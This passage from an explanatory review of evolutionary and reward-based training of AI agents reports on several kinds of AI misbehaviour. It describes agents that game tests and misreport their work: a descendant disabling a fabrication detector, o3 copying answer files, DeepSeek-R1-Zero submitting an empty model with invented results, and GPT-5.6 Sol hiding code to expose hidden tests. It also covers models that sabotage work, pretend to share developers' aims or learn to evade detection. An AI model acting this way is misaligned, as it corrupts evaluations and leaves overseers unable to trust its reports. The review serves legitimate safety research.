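| HyperAgents, Codex, terminal | 69.9% to 72.6% | 2 | 5 | +25% |

All sixteen champions lost some tasks, including those that improved on average. Some losses would appear even between two copies of the same agent. If an agent has a 10% chance of solving a task, it will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time, so one copy may solve the task once while the other never does. The counts of lost and gained tasks therefore overstate how many abilities disappeared or emerged.

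Eight of the eleven improved champions cost more to run per attempt, by up to 27%. An agent that costs more per attempt can still be cheaper overall if it needs fewer attempts. On the banking tasks, the AHE champion with the MiniSWE harness solved more tasks within four attempts than its starting agent did within eight, at a lower total cost.

Evolution used 70 of the 97 banking tasks, 50 of them to guide changes. The two HyperAgents champions improved by about 7 and 8 points on the 50 tasks that guided changes. On the 27 unused tasks, one did slightly worse than its starting agent and the other gained about 2 points. The two AHE champions gained about 4 and 5 points on the unused tasks. An average over all 97 tasks hides this difference between the methods.

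Wang and colleagues also tested the changes in some champions separately. In one terminal champion, each of two changes lowered the success rate when used alone, yet the whole champion did better than its starting agent. In two banking champions, one change alone worked better than the complete set. The value of a change therefore depends on what else is in the harness.

The researchers also produced new candidates from each champion, and the highest scorer did not have the most improved offspring in any of four comparisons. Some systems already try to allow for this. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by a measure of an agent together with all its descendants (a clade).

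### Telling an improvement from luck

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a harness can win a round by luck. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the main obstacle to evolving agents, because the search does produce better candidates but the scores are too noisy to identify them. The paper defines resolution as the smallest real improvement that an evaluation can reliably distinguish from noise.

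They tested this with 100 candidate "skills" (written instructions for an agent) on 11 terminal tasks. Each selection method used the results of only one or two attempts per task, and they ran many more attempts to determine which skills were really better. Choosing by the score from one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models that judged the records of the attempts did no better.

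Better candidates did exist. In a separate set of 100 skills, picking the best one for each task gave a success rate more than 3 percentage points higher than it would have if all the skills had been equally good. A difference this small is hard to detect with one or two attempts.

Zeng and colleagues then followed sixteen complete runs of two methods. The scores recorded during evolution rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested the same agents with eight attempts per task instead of one, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The gap arises because every round selects candidates that scored well by luck.

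Noise also makes it hard to compare evolutionary methods, because two runs of one method can end with agents of different quality. Let σ² be the variance from repeated tests of one agent and τ² the variance in true quality between runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

N = 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

runs of each method. On Terminal-Bench the combined standard deviation was typically 4.1 points. The median lead that nine papers on agent evolution reported for their own methods was 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take 2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23 runs, but only 6 of the 171 results in those papers averaged over more than one. *Beneath the Surface* has the same weakness where it proposes an evolutionary method of its own, which beat the next best by only 0.9 to 1.6 points using a single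 random seed.

Some published gains are far too large to be noise, but many of these came from loopholes in the scoring. Zeng and colleagues examined 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above 3 points. When they gave the original agent a single instruction from the evolved text, it recovered a median of 90% of the gain. The instruction typically suited a quirk of the scoring, such as a checker that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

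When selection is noisy, a real improvement of 2 points can't be distinguished from the noise, but the gain from a trick that works on nearly every task and adds 20 points is easy to detect. Noisy selection therefore favours loopholes, an effect that the robot experiments did not show.

DarwinX deals with noise by repeating its tests. On Terminal-Bench, it screened candidates with three attempts per task and confirmed the promising ones with five, and it also re-tested tasks already solved. Repetition helps, but five attempts are still few. If a change lowered the success rate on one task from 90% to 60%, a rule that flags three or fewer successes out of five would catch the loss 66% of the time. The same rule would also wrongly flag 8% of the tasks that had stayed at 90%, or about four in a set of 50.

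Stricter rules can also reject good candidates. Wang and colleagues replayed the admission decisions from their sixteen runs under a rule that required higher average success and allowed little regression. The stricter rule kept the best candidate in six runs, compared with fifteen under the original rules. The coin-toss result comes from tests with one or two attempts on a few terminal tasks, so it may not apply to DarwinX. Nobody has yet run the same tests on DarwinX's selection rule.

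### Loopholes and lost safeguards

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on a benchmark of software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that one descendant got a perfect score on a check for made-up tool use by disabling the detection instead of fixing the fault. The GenProg candidate that deleted the files of correct answers succeeded in much the same way.

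Evolution can also reduce the use of shortcuts. DarwinX audited its web agent's runs for actions that bypassed the application, such as altering its stored data directly. Before evolution, 293 of the 1,260 runs contained a confirmed violation, and afterwards 17 did. The evolved harness included procedures for working out what a task required and completing it through the application's own functions. Safeguards in the software that ran the agent may also have contributed to the improvement.

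Agents can also become less safe when the score doesn't measure safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studied "self-evolving" agents, broadly defined to include those that retrain their own model or collect lessons from experience. One was a coding agent that wrote down strategies from its attempts at ordinary software repairs. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any notes, and 54.4% after three rounds of note-taking. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

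The fitness criterion omitted refusal of harmful requests, since refusing them did not raise the score on the repair tasks. The experiment does not show why refusals became less frequent. The notes may have encouraged the agent to complete every task, which would be a trade-off between task completion and refusal, or any long addition to its instructions may have weakened the earlier training. Giving the agent equally long notes on an unrelated subject would help distinguish these explanations.

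Agents that retrained themselves also became less safe. Shao and colleagues tested several models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves, and safety declined in all of them. In two models measured every 10 training steps, safety declined gradually.

Memory can also lead an agent to pursue a proxy. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the researchers gave agents records of past actions and their ratings. Leading models often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, even when it harmed the user or the business. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds nobody had asked for because refunds had pleased earlier customers. The researchers wrote the records, so the cases show how a misleading memory can affect an agent but not how often such memories arise in actual use.

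Their figures on tools are harder to interpret because, unlike the refusal rates, they do not compare the agents before and after evolution. Agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. This shows that the agents were careless with tools, but it is not evidence that they became more careless as they evolved.

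### A model of search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to study what happens when agents direct their own evolution towards a mistaken goal. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and the first occurs with probability p. Each individual chooses between two actions. One action produces offspring only in the first state, and the other only in the second. If a fraction f of a lineage chooses the first action, the lineage grows fastest when f = p. At any other value, its average loss of growth per generation, in logarithms, is

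R_p(f) = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f)).

The population contains two lineages. The adapted lineage already has f = p and never changes. The other starts at a different value of f and searches for a better one. In each generation it creates n variants, each of which moves a random part of the way towards a target set by an evaluator. The evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a fixed share of the remaining distance.

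Suppose p is 0.6 and the searching lineage starts at 0.4, but the evaluator's target is mistakenly set at 0.5. A variant can cover at most half the distance to that target, and learning removes a tenth of what remains. After five generations, a lineage that creates one variant per generation has 14% of the distance left on average, while one that creates ten has about 3% left. More search brings the lineage to the wrong target sooner, and the progress the evaluator measures is the same as it would be if the target were right.

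Natural selection can correct the population because reproduction depends on what happens in the environment, whatever the evaluator's target. The adapted lineage grows faster and eventually replaces the other. If it starts as one individual in 10,000, the approximate time it needs to make up half the population depends on how wrong the target is:

| Evaluator's target (correct value 0.6) | Growth lost at the target | Generations until half are adapted |
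|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 460 |
| 0.3 | 0.192 | 48 |

A small error takes longer to correct because it gives the adapted lineage only a small advantage. Searching toward a wrong target may also be better than not searching. The searching lineage loses 0.081 per generation at its starting value of 0.4, so moving to 0.5 helps it, while moving to 0.3 harms it.

These results depend on strong assumptions:

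- Behaviour is a single number, and every variant moves towards the evaluator's target.
- The evaluator always identifies the closest variant.
- Individuals reproduce asexually, and everyone in a generation faces the same state of the environment.
- Some individuals have the correct behaviour from the start and never lose it. Without them natural selection has nothing to spread, because the model has no mutation.

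The model assumes that search moves towards the evaluator's target, so it is not evidence that real agents do this. It calculates how fast they would reach that target and how slowly selection would correct them. Experiments by Zeng and colleagues suggest that real evaluators are much less accurate, which would slow progress towards any target, right or wrong.

The correction is also hard to find in systems such as DarwinX. These systems choose parent harnesses by their benchmark results, so nothing in the program favours a harness that works better outside the benchmark. The nearest equivalent may be customers abandoning a bad agent, but they can do so only after release and only if they notice the fault.

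### Survival, retesting and change without a body

A change can break an agent's harness, although a harness has no battery to run down as a robot does. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits an agent to its archive only if the agent's code runs and the agent can still edit code. This viability threshold protects only the ability to keep evolving. The cost of running an agent is somewhat like a robot's energy use. The new method in *Beneath the Surface* accepts a child that scores the same as its parent if the child costs less to run.

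Post-evaluation is easier for language-model agents than for robots, since researchers can copy an agent exactly and run it many times without wearing it out. They still need enough tasks. The DarwinX experiment set aside 41, so solving one more raises the success rate by 2.4 percentage points.

Researchers can also test an agent in changed conditions by moving it to another benchmark. Wang and colleagues did this and counted how many of the new tasks each agent solved at least once. Seven of the eight banking champions solved fewer than their starting agents, while seven of the eight terminal champions solved more. However, six of the eight terminal champions had a lower average success rate than their starting agents. A different benchmark changes many things at once, so these results do not show which change caused a failure.

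In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed a simulated online shop one step at a time. They represented the shop as a network of data and tools, then added a function, created a shortcut or removed something. Because the network recorded how the parts depended on one another, the program could update everything a change affected and write tasks to match. This produced 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 test tasks, and 20 versions of an airline booking system. Agents that kept memories from earlier versions often used fewer tools but completed less of their tasks, because some of those memories were no longer true.

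## Do systems trained by reward show the same pattern?

Most AI systems that learn from a score do so by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Developers also use this method on large language models that have already learned to predict text. Reward designers can make the same mistakes as designers of fitness functions, such as leaving a loophole, omitting a quality they want, or training the agent in too few conditions.

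### What reward training shares with evolution

Both methods search for behaviour that scores well, but they make changes differently. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, a network with parameters θ (its connection strengths) takes action a in situation s with probability π(a | s). After each action, the algorithm changes the parameters by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ ln π(a | s).

- **α** is the learning rate, which the developer chooses.
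- **G** is the total reward that followed the action.
- **∇ ln π(a | s)** is the gradient, the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more likely.

Suppose a network has a single parameter, which a logistic curve converts into the probability of taking an action, and that probability is 20%. With a learning rate of 0.5, taking the action once and receiving a reward of 1 raises the probability to 27%. A reward of 2 would instead raise it to 36%, and a reward of 0 would leave it unchanged. The reward sets the size of the change, much as the number of offspring determines how fast a gene spreads.

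Evolution makes random mutations and then tests them, while the gradient gives a direction for each change. Evolution also compares members of a population, but reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single agent. Lehman points out that a fitness function scores an individual's whole trial, whereas traditional reinforcement learning gives a reward at every step. This last difference is smaller for language models that write code, because the reward often comes only when the finished program is tested.

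These differences affect which of the earlier failures to expect. An agent trained by reward can still find loopholes, since any action that earns a high reward becomes more common. Training involves no random mutation to erode unscored abilities, but it may still weaken them by changing parameters they share with the trained task. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes applies to either kind of search if its assumptions hold.

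### More capable agents and faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do more harm when the reward is wrong. They used simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each simulation they defined a "true" reward and one or more faulty proxies, for a total of nine proxies. Some proxies gave a quality the wrong weight, others replaced it with a different measure, and one covered only part of the road network.

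"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) trained neural networks of very different sizes, each using one of nine proxy rewards in place of the true reward, and then measured how much true reward they earned. With five of the proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five cases the drop was sudden, because networks above a certain size behaved completely differently.

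In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. Here is an invented example with nine cars on the highway and one waiting to join, each with 3 km to travel, in a trial that ends after 600 seconds:

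| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the nine highway cars | 24 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the agent's car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (the proxy) | 23.6 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Average journey time (the goal) | 127.5 s | 150 s |

In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across trials, even when training on the proxy did harm. A designer who checked the correlation on ordinary behaviour would have had little warning of this.

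Other kinds of capability mattered too. In Riverraid, the proxy gave smooth flying too little weight, and longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over the car's acceleration left the proxy score about the same but reduced the true reward.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Every detector they tried had less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

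Four of the nine proxies did no such harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, for example, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible also scored more game points when their networks were larger. The researchers deliberately wrote faulty proxies, so five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often rewards fail.

What counts as harm also depends on the choice of true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, at a higher total cost to the patient. The true reward measured that cost, so the larger networks did worse, although a patient who cared only about health would have preferred them.

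Later results do not support a general rule that larger models exploit faulty rewards more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares Pan and colleagues' finding with a result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter language model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

### The over-optimisation curve

Language models often learn from a reward that is itself a trained model. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. Nobody writes this reward down as a formula, so its faults are harder to inspect than those of an ordinary fitness function.

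*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens under heavy optimisation by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score as often as they liked.

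They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

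best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d).

Here α describes the initial gain and β the loss that builds up as optimisation continues (α is no longer the learning rate). In both cases the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The peak is at d = α / 2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the curve directly. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

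| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A designer who saw only the proxy's score would think 60,000 answers gave the best result. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

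Ordinary luck cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the winner's gold score would lag behind its proxy score but keep rising, as it did for the lucky candidates in the earlier example. The researchers think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores no longer match the gold model's.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

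The setup leaves out errors made by human judges. People sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, so a real reward model may match their judgments accurately and still be wrong.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should help. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula predicts that splitting the same total optimisation into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that each further round gains less. It also reports a similar decline in methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

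Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given set of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the qualities of the possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a particular prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, although it may still exploit errors in the reward model. More data raises the limit only slowly, from 3.9σ with 1,000 comparisons to 5.2σ with 300,000 if p is 1.

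The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The bound limits the possible gain but does not predict how much the true reward will fall if training goes too far.

Reward models also have specific weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight open reward models pairs consisting of a good answer and one altered to exploit them. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but some did far worse on particular kinds of alteration. One model chose correctly only 21% of the time when the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories, so a larger reward model from a different family may not be more reliable.

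### Loopholes in current agents

Developers now train many models to complete tasks with tools, such as command lines and file editors, which gives the models more ways to interfere with their scores. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on data processing, log analysis and similar work. Every task had both an honest solution and a possible shortcut. A separate program recalculated the answers and searched the record of each run for signs of cheating.

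In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find matching records in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it listed the files in the task folder, found one containing the answers, and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to submit a trained statistical model, and it read the program that checked submissions. That program never opened the model file, and the agent submitted an empty one along with invented results.

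The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through reinforcement learning after its initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but then learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%.

This is some of the most direct evidence that reward training increases the use of loopholes, but it comes from one pair of models, and their later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the comparison suggestive and advises against pooling rates of reward hacking from different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted loopholes in 21 text games, supports that caution: how often a model cheated in one setting did not predict what it did in another.

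Thaman also tried closing the loopholes, for example by removing access to files the agent did not need. Exploits fell by 88%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. However, some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, possibly because the honest solution had become harder to find than the shortcut, as often happens in evolutionary search.

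### One model, three time horizons

When an agent cheats on a test, the tester has to decide how to count the attempt. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited.

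| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | – |

Suppose the model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length and succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of that length would then be beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it, or within it, respectively.

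Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives credit for breaking the test. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Even under the standard method, any cheating that METR missed would have counted as success.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend in AI that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The choice of method would have changed how the model compared with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR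 says this did not change its conclusions.

The evaluation does not show why the model cheats, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often it cheats. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if a later model seemed to behave much better, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to avoid detection in a similar way, by not replicating in his test environment.

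*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) modelled how selecting AI models by their test results could have this effect. Each simulated model held a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value. Some harmful beliefs scored as well as beneficial ones. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a group designed to be deceptive, about 32% of the beliefs in the final population scored well but were harmful. That 32% includes harmful beliefs from other groups, so the deceptive group's share may not have tripled. The simulation contained no trained models and assumed that the test could not distinguish these harmful beliefs from beneficial ones.

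### Side effects of narrow training

Reward training can also change behaviour that the reward does not cover. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a small example, in which a language model with 4 billion parameters was trained against an automatic judge. The model's score for repeated phrases rose from 11.5 to 13.6 (lower is better), probably because the judge was not sensitive to repetition. Stray symbols and foreign-language fragments also appeared in its stories. A different training method, which started with easier criteria and compared answers in pairs, reduced the repetition score to 7.5. The effect of reward training on the general quality of the writing therefore depended on how the researchers designed the reward.

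Training on a narrow set of examples can cause more surprising changes. Thaman reports that in 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect that became known as emergent misalignment.

Two other studies from 2025 found related effects with different training. Taylor and colleagues trained models on examples of harmless cheating, such as exploiting a poorly designed score. The models then cheated in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In some evaluations, the model also sabotaged work or only pretended to share its developers' aims. Certain changes to the training reduced these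 effects.

These studies support the idea that training on one kind of bad behaviour can encourage others. Because they used different methods, they do not confirm the size of the effect in any one case. They also involved training on insecure code or cheating, so they are weak evidence that narrow training on an honest task would have the same effect.

Emergent misalignment resembles a correlated response in animal breeding more than decay through mutation. Random damage would make answers worse in many unrelated ways, but these models changed in a recognisable direction, probably because the same parameters affect several kinds of bad behaviour, just as one gene can affect several traits.

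### Taking AI safety problems back to evolution

In 2019, Lehman took five safety problems that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016, mainly for reinforcement learning, and asked how each would arise for an evolved office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | What could go wrong with the robot | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase on its way to a mess | People help choose which robots to breed |
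| Reward hacking | It earns credit for each mess it cleans, so it makes more | People judge the results or demonstrate good behaviour |
| Scalable oversight | It hides dirt under a rug because the judge takes only a quick look | A model learns when to ask for an expensive inspection |
| Safe exploration | A mutation makes a safe controller dangerous | Genomes that tolerate mutation, or a person who can block unsafe actions |
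| Changed conditions | It meets a situation that never came up in training | Evolution creates a wide range of test situations |

Safe exploration is a problem even when the fitness function is correct. A penalty for breaking vases can select for robots that avoid them, but some robots may have to break a vase before selection can favour those that don't. Breakages in simulation do no harm. Lehman argues that evolutionary robotics has been able to neglect such problems because its experiments usually take place in arenas with nothing valuable to break.

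He also proposes using evolution to make other AI systems safer. Methods that search for variety could generate unusual situations in which a trained system fails, and researchers have already evolved images that image-recognition networks misidentify with high confidence. He leaves open whether evolution creates safety problems of its own, because it does not follow a gradient and some versions have no explicit objective.

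### What human evolution implies for AI

Lehman suggests that biological evolution has in some sense solved several of these problems, for example by giving people empathy and moral instincts. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about risks from advanced AI, draw a more worrying lesson from human evolution. They argue, roughly, that natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced humans who want food, sex and many other things and do not generally aim to spread their genes. Once people became clever enough, they invented contraception. Training an AI system to score well, they argue, may likewise produce a system that pursues something other than a high score, and the difference may appear only when the system becomes much more capable.

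One reply is that this argument misdescribes what evolution selected for. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, but it isn't the trait. A farmer who breeds from the heaviest turkeys is selecting for weight, even though this raises the fitness of genes for weight. Natural selection also favours different traits as conditions change, as when dark moths did better on sooty trees and pale moths did better after the air cleared. On this view, evolution selected humans to enjoy sex, to want children and to care for them, among other things, and most people still do. Choosing to have fewer children is also old, since some foraging societies limited family size through infanticide. An AI system trained towards one fixed aim might therefore keep that aim more reliably than humans kept theirs.

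The reinforcement learning formula gives this reply some support. In the formula, the reward G only sets the size of each change to the agent, and nothing requires the agent to represent the reward or want it. The actions that earned reward in training may therefore predict the agent's later behaviour better than the reward function does.

Defenders of the original argument can accept much of this, but they answer that keeping the same desires offers little protection if those desires have different consequences in a new environment. Wanting sex used to lead to children far more reliably than it does now. General desires such as curiosity can also lead to new behaviour once people know more. And if people did aim to spread their genes, many more men would donate to sperm banks, where a donor can have hundreds of children with little effort.

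Natural selection had no designer whose intentions humans could betray, but an AI developer does have intentions, and they usually concern results rather than the desires that produce them. If a system keeps its original drives but stops producing the intended results, it has failed by the developer's standard. This is a case of thin sampling, because training did not include the conditions in which the drives no longer produce those results.

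*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* defends human evolution on different grounds. It measures success by the number of copies of human genes, which has grown enormously, and argues that a real failure would have been extinction. Its critics object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whether or not the total grows. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring, but each copy slightly reduces the fertility of the whole population. The gene will spread even as the population shrinks. One commenter on the essay rejects the critics' standard because a gene that spread to everyone would get a perfect score even if it cut the population from a million to ten.

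The size of the human population therefore does not show whether people pursue what selection favoured. Human evolution also happened only once and cannot be rerun, whereas developers can train many AI models under different rewards and conditions and see which behaviours persist.
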